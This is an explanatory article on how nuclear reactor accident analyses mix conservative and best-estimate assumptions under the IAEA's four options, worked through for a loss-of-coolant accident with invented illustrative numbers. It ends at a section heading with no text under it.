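# Mixed conservative and realistic options in deterministic safety analysis

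## What does a reactor accident analysis calculate, and where can conservatism be built in?

In deterministic safety analysis, analysts follow set rules to simulate how a nuclear power plant would respond to a postulated fault, then compare the result with a limit. Plant operators submit these analyses to get and keep a licence, and designers use them to decide how much emergency equipment a plant needs. A companion method, probabilistic safety analysis, is used to estimate how often faults happen and how often they damage the core.

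The simulation can be pessimistic throughout, realistic throughout, or a mix of the two. Engineers call a choice conservative if it makes the calculated result worse than they expect in reality, and a best estimate if it comes as close to reality as knowledge allows, with no deliberate bias. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many states adopt in their own regulations, sorts the combinations into four numbered options in *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). A single accident is enough to show which parts of an analysis can be combined in this way.

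### From the broken pipe to the calculated temperature

Most power reactors hold their fuel, pellets of uranium oxide, in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding. Water under pressure flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the US rule on emergency cooling in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a loss-of-coolant accident as a hypothetical pipe break through which water escapes faster than the ordinary make-up system can replace it. Analysts must consider breaks up to the complete severing of the largest pipe in the circuit, with water escaping from both ends.

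When the pipe breaks, the pressure drops, part of the water flashes into steam and much of the rest leaves through the hole. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive products of past fission keep decaying and at first still give off a few per cent of full power as heat. Once the water level sinks below the tops of the tubes, only steam cools the uncovered part, and it does so poorly, so the cladding heats up. Hot zirconium then reacts with the steam, which releases more heat and some hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Meanwhile the emergency core cooling system injects water, the level rises again, and the tubes cool. If they have become too brittle by then, they may break up as the water reaches them, and the core may lose the shape that lets water flow through it.

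An analyst calculates all this with a code, meaning a computer program together with the physical models in it. The analyst describes the plant as a network of connected volumes and structures and sets its state at the moment of the break. The code then solves for pressures, flows and temperatures through the accident. From the results, the analyst takes the peak cladding temperature, which is the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches at any moment. US rules limit it to 2200 °F (1204 °C, often rounded to 1200 °C) and set four more criteria. Oxidation may not use up more than 17% of the cladding's thickness anywhere, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

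An accident analysis requires more than one run of the code. The largest break is not necessarily the worst, so US licensees must calculate enough break sizes and locations to be confident that they have included the most severe case. Analysts also repeat the simulation of the same break to calculate other quantities, such as the pressure in the containment building or the radioactive release, each of which has its own limit.

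### Four places to be pessimistic

Analysts can build conservatism into the code itself by replacing a realistic physical model with one that errs toward a worse outcome. For cladding oxidation, the IAEA's *Accident Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2002) describes using a formula that gives an upper bound on the extent of the reaction and the heat it releases. Analysts can also overestimate the decay heat in this way. With both overestimates, the simulated cladding heats up faster than it would with either alone.

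Engineers can also leave the code realistic and give it unfavourable inputs. These inputs are the initial conditions, meaning the state of the plant when the accident starts (power, pressure, temperature, flow), and the boundary conditions, meaning what acts on the plant afterwards, such as the performance of a pump or the setting at which a safety signal trips. A plant's operating rules permit a range for each input. A conservative analyst might start the accident with the reactor at the top of its permitted power range, although the plant may spend little time there. However, the IAEA's 2019 guide does not require analysts to combine conditions that cannot occur together. For example, the highest decay heat and the most uneven distribution of power in the core occur at different times in the life of a fuel load.

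The IAEA's 2002 report uses an example to show that no single set of inputs is conservative for every question. Assuming that the containment building sheds heat poorly is pessimistic when calculating peak pressure in the building. The same assumption is optimistic when checking whether a safety system that starts on a high-pressure signal will start in time, because it makes the signal come earlier.

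The third place to build in conservatism is systems availability, the analyst's assumption about which safety equipment will work. In the broken-pipe accident, the standard example is an emergency diesel generator that fails to start, so the cooling pumps it should power don't run. The IAEA wants analysts to assume that a control system works only if it would make the accident worse. It also has them assume that operators do nothing useful for some minimum time, for example 30 minutes for actions in the control room or 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

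The acceptance criterion, the limit that the calculated result must not exceed, can also be conservative, and the regulator usually decides how conservative it is. The goal is to keep the core in a state that water can cool, but no instrument or code reports this as a single number, so regulators set limits on quantities that stand in for it. The *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), a history of the US emergency-cooling rules and the experiments behind them, traces both the temperature limit and the oxidation limit to that purpose. A regulator who sets such a limit below the point where trouble is expected adds conservatism before the analysis begins. The IAEA's numbered options differ only in code, inputs and systems availability, so two analyses under the same option can still differ in how conservative they are overall.

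### One failure more

The analyst assumes a failed diesel generator because of the single failure criterion, which requires the plant to cope with the accident even if one component of the safety equipment needed for it also fails. The analyst counts the broken pipe and whatever the break damages, then adds one further failure. The failed component must be the one whose loss makes the result worst for the limit being checked.

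Under the single-failure criterion, a plant that needs one set of emergency pumps to cool the core must have at least two. If the operator may take a set out of service for maintenance, the analyst must count that set as unavailable too, and the plant needs at least three. National practice varies. According to the IAEA's 2002 report, analysts normally apply the criterion to active equipment such as pumps, and less to passive equipment, and in Germany and Switzerland they may also assume a failure and a repair at the same time.

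The single-failure criterion is a crude rule. It does not depend on how likely a component such as a diesel generator is to fail, and it assumes one failure by convention, although two could occur. Its weakness is that a common cause, such as a flood or a shared design fault, can disable every copy of a component at once. Duplicating equipment does not protect against this, and regulators deal with it in a separate class of accidents.

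### How often, and how pessimistic

Analysts sort faults into plant states, mainly by how often they expect them to occur. Anticipated operational occurrences, such as a pump trip, are faults expected during a plant's life. Design basis accidents are rarer, and engineers size the safety systems to control them. Design extension conditions are more severe than design basis accidents or involve more failures. A loss of coolant can fall into any of these categories, depending on the size of the leak and what else goes wrong.

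| Plant state | Indicative frequency per year | A loss of coolant of this kind | What the analysis should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | above 1 in 100 | very small leak from a failed instrument line | no fuel damage, no barrier fails as a result |
| Design basis accident | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 | pipe break, with safety systems working apart from the single failure | coolable core, at most minor radiological effects off site |
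| Design extension condition without significant fuel degradation | no fixed band | pipe break and complete loss of either high-pressure or low-pressure emergency cooling | core does not melt |
| Design extension condition with core melting | no fixed band | pipe break with no emergency cooling | containment stays intact |

The frequencies are an example from some states that the IAEA gave in 2019, and they are less definite than they look. A fault expected once in 100,000 years is a design basis accident in that scheme, but it is beyond the design basis in the scheme the IAEA published in 2002, which came with a warning to read the numbers qualitatively. Some accidents also stay in their category whatever their frequency, because they represent a type of danger the plant needs protection against. Designers still have to consider a molten core, even if its estimated frequency is low.

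Limits are stricter for more frequent events. The amount of pessimism in the analysis also depends on the plant state, and the worst accidents get the least pessimistic treatment. The IAEA rules out a fully realistic analysis for design basis accidents. For design extension conditions, it drops the single failure criterion and accepts best estimates of what operators do, and for core melting it prefers a realistic analysis as far as practicable. One reason is that these scenarios already include several failures, so choosing them is itself pessimistic. Another is that there are too few experiments on melting cores to estimate how wrong the models might be. Anticipated occurrences get two analyses, a realistic one with the ordinary control systems working and a conservative one that counts only the safety systems.

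### Two margins

If the calculated peak cladding temperature is 1100 °C and the limit is 1204 °C, engineers call the 104 °C difference the safety margin. The IAEA's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) explains why this term is misleading. Strictly, the margin is the difference between the value actually reached in the plant and the value at which something fails. Engineers often know neither value precisely, so in practice they use the difference between the calculated value and the regulator's limit. The strict margin is better called the margin to failure, and the practical one the margin to the criterion.

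Write *F* for the temperature at which the cladding really fails, *C* for the criterion, *P* for the calculated (predicted) peak and *A* for the peak that the accident would actually produce. Then

$$F - A = (F - C) + (C - P) + (P - A).$$

The left side is the margin to failure, and the middle term on the right is the margin to the criterion. With the invented values *F* = 1300, *C* = 1204, *P* = 1100 and *A* = 800, the margin to failure is 500 degrees. Of this, 96 comes from the regulator setting the criterion below the failure point, 104 is the margin to the criterion, and 300 comes from conservative choices in the code, the inputs and the systems assumed to fail. Only the 104 appears in the licence application.

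A more pessimistic model raises *P*. It moves degrees from the middle term to the last one without changing the total, so the plant is as safe as before. Pessimism improves safety only if the smaller visible margin leads someone to change the plant, for example by running it at lower power or installing larger pumps. Conversely, a more realistic analysis widens the margin to the criterion, and the operator may use the extra room to raise the power, which raises *A*. The IAEA said in 2003 that there were several examples of better computational tools that could allow a power increase with no change to the acceptance criteria.

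According to the same report, a zero margin to the criterion does not mean that the core has lost its coolable shape. The opposite error is harder to see, because *F* can turn out lower than people thought. In 2014 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new cladding criteria after research had found further ways the tubes become brittle in a loss-of-coolant accident (NRC, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, 2014). Mark Edward Leyse petitioned the commission twice to amend its rules, citing experiments in which researchers had severely damaged bundles of fuel rods. The NRC turned both petitions down in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. The 2200 °F limit still stood in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

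### Ignorance and chance

The calculated peak differs from the real one because of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, such as of exactly how fast an alloy oxidises at a given temperature or how well a half-empty core cools. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether the diesel generator starts on the day. Better experiments reduce epistemic uncertainty. Analysts can't use experiments to predict whether a particular generator will start, but they can use a good record of past starts to estimate how often such generators fail.

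For this reason the IAEA wants analysts to separate uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, and to measure them differently. It prefers to measure the first by comparing the code's results with experiments, and the second from operating plants' records, for example of the power and pressure at which they actually run. Conservatism in the code therefore roughly covers gaps in knowledge, while conservatism in the inputs and the systems roughly covers chance. There are exceptions. The IAEA's 2003 report lists discrepancies between a plant's documents and the actual plant as a source of error, and these affect the inputs but are not random. It also lists the analyst, who may model the plant in too little detail or assume the wrong starting conditions.

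An analyst who fixes an input at its worst permitted value does not need to know why the input is uncertain. For example, the reactor's power at the moment of the break may be uncertain because it fluctuates or because the instruments are imprecise, but the top of the range covers both. To replace that worst value with a statistical distribution, the analyst needs to know which kind of uncertainty it is and needs data to estimate how wide it is.

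## Which options does the IAEA distinguish?

The IAEA's 2019 guide distinguishes four options. Each specifies three of the choices that an analyst can make pessimistically or realistically: the code, the systems availability and the inputs.

| Option | Code | Systems availability | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative approach | conservative | conservative | conservative |
| 2. Combined approach | best estimate | conservative | conservative |
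| 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | best estimate | conservative | best estimate, with some held at their most unfavourable values |
| 4. Realistic approach | best estimate | best estimate | best estimate, with no quantified uncertainty |

Going down the table, the analyst drops conservative assumptions first in the code, then in most of the inputs, and last in the systems. Three columns with two settings each would allow eight combinations, but the table includes only those in this sequence. For instance, no row pairs a conservative code with realistic inputs.

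For the broken pipe, an analyst using Option 1 applies the upper-bound formula for cladding oxidation and assumes that the reactor is at the top of its permitted power range when the accident begins and that a diesel generator fails to start. Under Option 2, the analyst replaces the upper-bound formula with the most accurate one available and changes nothing else. Under Option 3, the analyst still assumes that the generator fails, but can take the starting power from the plant's operating records, and calculates how far uncertainties in the code and inputs could shift the result. Under Option 4, the analyst assumes that the reactor is at its usual power when the accident begins and that the generator starts.

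The options also give different kinds of answer. Options 1 and 2 give a pessimistic value, such as a peak cladding temperature of 1100 °C, which the analyst compares directly with the limit. Option 3 gives a range of temperatures with probabilities attached. The usual requirement, called 95/95, is to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results meet the criterion. Option 4 gives a single temperature, which is as likely to be too low as too high if the analyst has removed all bias, with no indication of how large the error might be.

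The systems column covers only whether equipment works, and the analyst makes a separate assumption about how well it works. Under Options 1 and 2, the analyst assumes that a working emergency pump performs at whichever end of its range is worse for the limit in question. Under Option 3, the analyst treats the pump's performance as another uncertain quantity in the statistics but keeps the generator failure as a fixed assumption.

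### What counts as conservative

The IAEA classes Options 1, 2 and 3 as conservative, in decreasing order of conservatism. This matters because the agency's design requirements, which rank above the guide, call for a conservative analysis of design basis accidents. The requirement covers conservative models as well as conservative assumptions and inputs, so on a strict reading only Option 1 would satisfy it. The guide defines "conservative" more broadly, so an analyst can meet the requirement with a realistic code and even many realistic inputs.

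Option 3 counts as conservative for two reasons. The analyst still assumes the failed generator, and uses statistics to estimate the bad end of the range rather than its middle. Without the statistics, a result from the same code and inputs would be much harder to call conservative. For this reason, the IAEA says that analysts need to identify, quantify and combine the uncertainties in an Option 3 analysis of a design basis accident.

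The decreasing order applies to the assumptions, and the calculated temperatures usually follow it, but not always, because pessimistic choices can cancel each other out. In the first edition of the guide, published in 2009, the IAEA gave the example of assuming too little friction between steam and water. This can make the upper part of the core hotter in the calculation, which is pessimistic. But it also leaves more water in the cooling system than there would really be, so the simulated core refills too early in the next stage of the accident, which is optimistic.

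Options 2 and 3 are distinct in principle, but analysts often mix them, using realistic inputs where they have plenty of data and pessimistic ones where data are scarce. Under the 2009 edition, analysts following Option 3 should use a realistic input only if they know its uncertainty or probability distribution, and a conservative value otherwise. An Option 3 analysis can therefore contain many of the same pessimistic inputs as an Option 2 analysis, but under Option 3 the analyst combines the uncertainties statistically.

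### From two columns to three

The IAEA's 2002 report on accident analysis contains an earlier, unnumbered version of the list. It describes three typical combinations, which correspond roughly to Options 1, 2 and 3. In the first, both the models and the data are conservative. In the second, analysts switch to best-estimate models but keep the pessimistic data. In the third, they use best estimates for both and usually add an uncertainty analysis.

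The 2002 list has only two columns because the report's definition of "data" includes assumptions about which equipment works. An analysis that uses a realistic code and realistic starting power but assumes a failed generator has no clear place in the list, because the report defines a best-estimate analysis as one free of deliberate pessimism, and assuming the worst single failure is deliberately pessimistic. By 2009, systems availability had its own column and this combination had its own row, Option 3.

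The 2002 report also describes an approach that the later tables omit. An analyst could run a fairly realistic simulation and compare the result with a target stricter than the official limit, such as a containment pressure somewhat below the design pressure. This puts the conservatism in the criterion, for which the later tables have no column. The IAEA noted that the actual margin between such a target and the official limit may be hard to quantify.

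In its report, the IAEA already suggested combining conservative and realistic analysis, as the options in the middle of the list do. Fully conservative analysis seemed unwarranted because mature best-estimate codes were widely available and nearly all power reactor designs had an extensive database. Fully realistic analysis was not always possible because nobody could quantify a code's uncertainty for every phenomenon in every accident. The IAEA added that best-estimate codes with best-estimate data were not yet common in licensing.

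In 2009 the IAEA reported that many states were using Option 2 and that several were moving towards Option 3. In 2019 it described Option 2 as common for design basis accidents and Option 3 as accepted for some of them.

### Two meanings of Option 4

The first two rows are the same in the 2009 and 2019 editions, and the other two changed. In both editions, every option after the first uses a best-estimate code.

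| | 2009 edition | 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Option 3, name | Best estimate | Best estimate plus uncertainty |
| Option 3, inputs | realistic with uncertainty, some at their most unfavourable values | best estimate, some at their most unfavourable values |
| Option 4, name | Risk informed | Realistic |
| Option 4, systems availability | taken from probabilistic safety analysis | best estimate |
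| Option 4, inputs | realistic with uncertainties | best estimate |

Option 3 changed mostly in wording. In 2009, as in 2002, "best estimate analysis" normally included an evaluation of the uncertainties. By 2019 the IAEA had made this explicit in the option's name, and it uses "realistic" for a best-estimate analysis without an uncertainty evaluation.

Option 4 became a different kind of analysis between its 2009 and 2019 versions, as the diesel generator example shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the generator fails to start once in every hundred attempts. Under Options 1 to 3, the analyst assumes that it fails if that is the worst single failure, regardless of the failure rate. Under the 2009 version of Option 4, the analyst takes the rate into account. In a simple analysis, this would mean simulating the accident with and without the generator and weighting the two cases 99% and 1%.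 Under the 2019 version, the analyst assumes that the generator starts, because that is the most likely outcome.

The older version of Option 4 therefore takes more work. It requires both the uncertainty analysis of Option 3 and a probabilistic analysis of the plant's equipment and of how often actions to limit the accident succeed, while the 2019 version requires neither.

In 2009 the IAEA described Option 4 only briefly and said it was not yet widely used. Dusic, Dutton and colleagues (2014) set out a fuller proposal, with examples, in *Combining Insights from Probabilistic and Deterministic Safety Analyses in Option 4*. They kept the realistic code and derived the availability of the safety systems probabilistically. They called Option 4 a research option and expected it to remain one for some time.

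In that statement, Dusic and colleagues were describing the link to probabilistic analysis as research. A reader who interprets the number using the 2019 table could wrongly conclude that realistic analysis of severe accidents was experimental in 2014. The IAEA had reported in 2009 that several states used best-estimate methods for accidents beyond the design basis, and that analysts usually left out the uncertainty analysis when choosing measures to limit the consequences. Later work on the link to probabilistic analysis is sometimes called "extended best estimate plus uncertainty", and papers that cite the 2009 edition generally use the number in its old sense.

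The 2019 edition thus added a row for a kind of analysis that engineers were already doing and removed the row for one that was still in development. The IAEA may have made this change because of the accidents the guide had to cover. It updated the guide partly to match safety requirements revised after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the guide now gives detailed advice on design extension conditions, for which a realistic analysis is often the practical choice.

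### Which option for which plant state

The IAEA matches the options to the plant states as follows.

| Plant state | What the analyst wants to find out | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence, realistic analysis | whether the ordinary control systems can stop the fault from becoming an accident | 4 |
| Anticipated operational occurrence, conservative analysis | whether the safety systems can cope without the control systems | 2 or 3 |
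| Design basis accident | whether the safety systems, and later the operators, can bring the plant to a safe state | usually 2, sometimes 3, never 4 |
| Design extension condition without significant fuel degradation | whether the plant can prevent a core melt | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Design extension condition with core melting | whether the containment holds | 4 as far as practicable |

Option 1 is missing from the table because it remains only as an exception. Normal operation has no option number, but the IAEA wants a realistic analysis of it that accounts for uncertainty in how the plant's systems perform.

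The realistic and conservative analyses of an anticipated occurrence, such as a pump trip, can give different results. In the realistic analysis, the analyst normally ignores uncertainty. If the control systems can handle the trip without shutting down the reactor, the plant can return to normal operation once the pump is repaired. In the conservative analysis, the analyst makes the same assumptions as for a design basis accident. A plant that passed the conservative test but failed the realistic one would be safe, but it would shut down more often than its owner wants.

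For design extension conditions without significant fuel degradation, the analyst can choose any of three options. An analyst who chooses Option 4 must address cliff edge effects, which are abrupt, severe changes in plant behaviour caused by a small change in an input. A best-estimate result can appear safe and still lie close to such an edge. The IAEA therefore wants analysts to repeat the calculation with more pessimistic values for the inputs that matter most and show that the barriers still hold. This sensitivity analysis does not estimate how likely the pessimistic values are.

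"Best estimate" in the systems column also means different things in different plant states. For an anticipated occurrence, the analyst counts on the ordinary control systems. The analyst does not count on them for a design extension condition without significant fuel degradation, because one simulated sequence may represent several initial faults, some of which would have disabled the controls, and because the equipment may not withstand the conditions inside the plant. Analysts also leave out portable equipment when the aim is to show that the design is adequate. With a melting core, they may count on a safety system only if they can show with reasonable confidence that its failure is not part of the scenario and that it would survive. Option 4 is more realistic than the other options, but its assumptions about equipment are still cautious for severe accidents.

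The IAEA also accepts Option 4 for two tasks outside this scheme. Analysts can use it to justify the operator actions that procedures prescribe, and they can use best-estimate modelling when a plant event may call for a short-term relaxation of regulatory requirements.

### Where Option 1 survives

Analysts adopted the fully conservative approach (Option 1) in the early days of reactor safety because it was simple and because large pessimistic allowances made up for what they did not know. They also expected one sufficiently pessimistic calculation to cover many similar accidents. In 2009 the IAEA still recommended a conservative analysis for accidents with large margins to the criteria, because it was simple and economical. In 2014 Dusic and colleagues described Option 1 as still in use. In 2019 the IAEA called it rarely used and no longer suggested it, except where scientific knowledge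 and experimental support are limited. Older analyses may still rest on it.

The exception follows from what the other options require. Option 2 requires analysts to understand the uncertainties in the code well, because the pessimistic inputs have to compensate for them. Option 3 requires them to quantify those uncertainties. For a design basis accident involving a poorly understood phenomenon, they may be able to do neither, and Option 4 is ruled out, so they need a model pessimistic enough to cover what they don't know.

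Even for Option 1, the IAEA wants comparisons with experiments to show that a conservative code is conservative for the limit in question. A few experiments might be enough to show that a formula overestimates oxidation, whereas finding the statistical distribution of its error would take many more. Without experiments, the analyst has to judge which direction is pessimistic, and the steam and water example shows how that judgement can go wrong.

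For melting cores, the IAEA recommends Option 4 with sensitivity analyses, although the shortage of experiments might seem to favour Option 1 there too. The two recommendations are consistent because the requirement for a conservative analysis applies to design basis accidents, while the design requirements permit a best-estimate analysis of the measures that protect the containment in design extension conditions. In 2002 the IAEA reported that engineers still widely used conservative models for accidents beyond the design basis, simply to avoid the cost of developing realistic ones.

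## How does a best-estimate code with conservative inputs work?

Analysts with plenty of experimental evidence don't need a deliberately pessimistic code. Under Option 2, the combined approach, they simulate the accident with a realistic code but make pessimistic assumptions about the inputs and about which equipment fails. They have to find which input values make the result worse, then show that those values are pessimistic enough to cover the code's remaining errors.

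### Checking the code

The analyst first validates the code by comparing its results with measurements. The IAEA describes four kinds of test for this in its 2019 guide. Basic tests are simple cases, some of which have an exact mathematical solution. Separate effect tests isolate one phenomenon, such as water rising past hot tubes. Integral effect tests reproduce most of an accident at once, though often in a smaller facility or with substitute materials. The fourth kind uses data from real plants, such as start-up tests or the record of a pump trip.

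Analysts need a range of tests because a code can match one set of measurements closely and miss another badly. A small facility also can't reproduce everything that happens in a full-size reactor, so the analyst has to list the phenomena it misrepresents and allow for them in some other way. In 2009 the IAEA asked for two rounds of validation, one by the code's developers and one by people independent of them, using different experiments if possible.

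The result also depends on the analyst, who decides how many volumes to divide the plant into. A different division can give a different temperature. The IAEA wants analysts to use, as far as possible, a division that has already reproduced an experiment on the same kind of accident, because a good match with one division is weak evidence for results from another.

By the end of validation, the analyst should know how far the code's results tend to be from the measurements, and over what range of conditions. For a single quantity such as the peak cladding temperature, this can be a list of temperature differences.

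### From one limit to one set of inputs

Next the analyst picks one acceptance criterion, such as the 1204 °C limit on peak cladding temperature, and runs a sensitivity study to find the inputs that matter most to it. The analyst changes an input, reruns the code and sees how far and in which direction the result moves. If warmer emergency water gives a higher peak temperature, the warm end of the range is the unfavourable one. For practical reasons analysts can vary only a limited number of inputs, so they concentrate on those with the largest effect.

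Analysts also have to keep the inputs consistent with one another. The pressure, temperature and water level in the cooling system together determine how much water it holds, so an analyst who changes each of them independently may start the simulated accident with an amount of water that the plant could not contain.

The analyst then sets each important input to the unfavourable end of the range that the plant's operating rules permit. The range must cover the worst conditions expected over the plant's lifetime, including the effects of ageing, such as deposits building up in the steam generators. The analyst must also assume that the break happens at a bad moment in the plant's operation, but may leave out operating conditions that are both very rare and very brief.

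Since 2019, the IAEA has allowed conservative analyses to leave out combinations of values that cannot physically occur. In 2009 it allowed this only in realistic analyses, and described conservative analysts as combining the limiting values even when they could not occur together.

With the inputs fixed, the analyst assumes the single failure that is worst for the chosen criterion. Some analysts also assume that the plant loses grid power at the most harmful moment. Because a broken pipe together with a loss of grid power is less likely than a broken pipe alone, the IAEA accepts that some criteria should change when both are assumed.

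Finally, the analyst runs the code for a range of break sizes and locations. The IAEA recommended in 2009 that the steps between sizes be fine enough to show any peak in the result. The analyst compares the highest temperature from these runs with the limit and reports the margin.

### Why each criterion needs its own inputs

An input value that is pessimistic for one criterion can be optimistic for another, so the analyst has to go back to the sensitivity studies for a second criterion. The IAEA's *Incorporation of advanced accident analysis methodology into safety analysis reports* (2003) gives three examples.

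| Accident | Quantity | Unfavourable for one check | Unfavourable for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break | pressure in the containment building | high, for the strength of the building | low, for the speed at which water refills the core |
| Small pipe break | temperature of the emergency water | warm, for cooling the core | cold, for thermal shock to the reactor vessel |
| Broken steam line | water droplets leaving with the steam | few, for a restart of the chain reaction | many, for the loss of water from the steam generator |

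In the large break, low pressure in the building slows the refilling of the core because steam takes up more room at low pressure and holds back the rising water. If an analyst chose assumptions that give a high building pressure and reused them to calculate the cladding temperature, the result would be too low.

The conservative choice is less obvious for a steam line break. A steam line carries steam from a steam generator to the turbine. If it breaks, the water in the steam generator boils violently and cools the water in the reactor, and colder water can restart the chain reaction. Water that escapes as droplets has not boiled, so it takes less heat with it. Assuming few droplets therefore gives the strongest cooling. An analyst who wants to know how much water the steam generator could lose has to assume many droplets.

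Separate analyses can still produce conflicting demands on the plant. Heating the emergency water protects the vessel from thermal shock but makes the water worse at cooling the core. If analysts are very pessimistic in both calculations, they may find no water temperature that meets both limits, even though one exists.

Calculating radioactive releases requires yet another set of inputs. The analyst chooses unfavourable values for quantities that hardly affect the cladding temperature, such as the amount of each radioactive substance in the fuel, the leak rate of the containment building and the chemical form of the iodine. One broken pipe can therefore require several Option 2 analyses, each with its own inputs and possibly its own single failure.

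### What the inputs have to make up for

A best-estimate code may underestimate the temperature, so the IAEA's Option 2 requires conservative inputs that sufficiently compensate for the code's uncertainties.

A short derivation shows what the condition requires. Write *f*(*x*) for the peak temperature that the code calculates from inputs *x*. Let *x*<sub>c</sub> be the conservative inputs and *x*<sub>r</sub> the real ones on the day of the accident. The calculated peak is then *P* = *f*(*x*<sub>c</sub>). The actual peak is *A* = *f*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) + *e*, where *e* is the amount by which the code underestimates the temperature. The calculated peak is at least as high as the actual one when

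$$f(x_c) - f(x_r) \ge e.$$

The left side is what the conservative inputs add to the result, and the right side is the code's error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conservative inputs give a peak temperature of 1100 °C and that the code may underestimate it by up to 100 degrees. If the real inputs would give 850 °C, the conservative inputs add 250 degrees, which covers the error. But if the plant is close to its unfavourable limits when the pipe breaks, the real inputs might give 1040 °C. The conservative inputs then add only 60 degrees, and the actual peak could reach 1140 °C. This is still below the limit of 1204 °C, but the calculated 1100 °C is no longer an upper bound.

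The pessimism in the inputs therefore covers uncertainty about the state of the plant, and only the margin left over can cover errors in the code. Some margin usually remains, because many inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst values at once. An input that is normally near its unfavourable end adds almost nothing to this margin.

The assumed equipment failure also makes the result worse, but the IAEA's condition includes only the inputs as compensation. This is prudent because, if the diesel generator did fail in the accident, assuming its failure would provide no margin between the calculated temperature and the actual one.

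To support the claim that the inputs compensate for uncertainty in the code's models, the IAEA asks analysts to combine code validation, conservative choices and sensitivity studies on those models. For example, an analyst might vary the formula for heat transfer to steam by as much as experiments suggest it could be wrong, and check that the calculated temperature changes by less than the pessimistic inputs added. The analyst has to do this for each accident, because different models matter in different accidents. The IAEA gives no figure for how much the inputs must compensate, but analysts can test this numerically by running an Option 3 analysis of the same accident.

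Conservative inputs can compensate for a code that gets the size of an effect wrong, but they help much less when the code leaves the effect out. According to the IAEA's 2003 report on analysis methods, system codes, which simulate the whole cooling system, assume that the water in each volume is well mixed. They perform poorly when cold emergency water forms a layer under warmer water, a condition that matters for thermal shock. Changing the starting power or the pump flow will not make such a code produce a layer. Engineers instead take the overall flows and temperatures from the system code and calculate the mixing with a separate method.

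### Two versions of the condition

In the 2009 edition of its guide, the IAEA recommended conservative inputs to ensure that "all uncertainties associated with the code models and plant parameters are bounded". In the 2019 edition, it instead described Option 2 as "assuming that all uncertainties associated with the code models are well established", and said that the plant parameters should be conservative, based on operating experience.

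A reader could conclude from the 2009 sentence that pessimistic inputs cover any errors in the code, even if nobody knows how large those errors are. The 2019 wording starts from the assumption that the errors are known. The IAEA also replaced "bounded" with the softer "sufficiently compensated", which leaves more to the judgement of the analyst and the regulator.

Practice has probably changed less than the wording. The 2009 edition also called for validation, sensitivity studies and a demonstration for each application that the result was conservative. It already included doubts about relying on a single bounding run, chosen by expert opinion, when the result is close to the limit. If the calculated temperature is 700 °C and the limit is 1204 °C, a 100-degree error in the code would not matter much, but at 1150 °C it could determine whether the plant meets the limit.

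The condition sets a minimum for pessimism but no maximum, and too much pessimism causes problems. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by a group of UK nuclear operators, shows how quickly pessimism accumulates in radiation dose estimates. If three factors are multiplied together and each is ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. Peak cladding temperature is not a simple product of its inputs, so pessimism does not multiply in this way, but the analyst may still not notice how much has built up.

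Excessive pessimism can also lead engineers to change a plant for the worse. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank for heat-generating radioactive liquid, which designers fitted with four cooling coils to handle the most active liquid. This provided too much cooling in operation, so the operators took two coils out of use. A later review found that liquid could have leaked into an idle coil and flowed out past the shielding when somebody reopened it. Nobody detected unusual radiation, but the potential fault arose from the original pessimism. According to the IAEA's 2003 report on methods, overly conservative analysis also led designers to add a system that injects emergency water into the top of the reactor vessel at some plants.

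### When a pessimistic input lowers the result

Sometimes the worst value of an input lies between the ends of its range, or the end that looks pessimistic gives the better result. In a 2009 IAEA example of a small pipe break, the water drains slowly and part of the core sits in a boiling mixture of water and steam bubbles. Assuming high core power adds heat, but it also produces more bubbles, so the mixture swells and covers more of the tubes. The calculated peak temperature may then be too low.

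Suppose an analyst runs the code for a small break at three starting powers. The numbers are invented.

| Starting power, % of nominal | Calculated peak, °C | Margin to 1204 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1020 | 184 |
| 96 | 1130 | 74 |
| 102 | 1070 | 134 |

Between 90% and 96% the extra heat has the larger effect, and above 96% the swelling does, so the margin is smallest at 96%, where it is 74 degrees. The plant is permitted to run at that power. An analyst who tested only the two ends would find that high power is worse, set the power to 102% and report a margin of 134 degrees. If the pipe broke while the plant was at 96%, using 102% in the calculation would give a peak 60 degrees lower than using the real power. If the other inputs were the same, the left side of the inequality above would then be negative, leaving nothing to cover the code's errors.

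Even the third run does not establish the highest peak, because 95% or 98% might give a higher one than 96%. The IAEA advises stepping through break sizes finely enough to find the peaks, and the same approach makes sense for an input like this.

This problem comes from the inputs, so Option 2 shares it with Option 1. Replacing the pessimistic code with a realistic one does not help, because the analyst still sets the power to the wrong value. The realistic code may even make the problem worse, since pessimistic models in the old code might have covered the missing 60 degrees by accident.

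In the IAEA's friction example, too little friction between steam and water is pessimistic in one phase of the accident and optimistic in the next. This problem belongs to Option 1, where engineers deliberately build the low friction into the code. Under Option 2 they use a realistic value, which removes the deliberate bias in both phases. The friction model still has some error, and the analyst can't assume that its effect is always pessimistic or always optimistic, so the sensitivity studies should include both more and less friction.

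An input's effect can also change direction during an accident. An input that empties the reactor faster is pessimistic at first, but many plants start their emergency pumps when the pressure falls below a set value, and a faster loss of pressure may start them earlier. In 2009 the IAEA wanted analysts to check how their conservative assumptions interact with these settings. In 2019 it warned that conservative assumptions can produce an unrealistic order and timing of events. The order and timing matter because people may use the same simulation to judge how the accident unfolds, as well as the temperature.

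According to the 2019 guide, if analysts choose the values by engineering judgement, there is a high risk that they will apply them wrongly and get a result that is not conservative. In the small break, for example, judgement can mislead because it seems obvious, even without a calculation, that more power means a hotter core.

### Changing one input at a time

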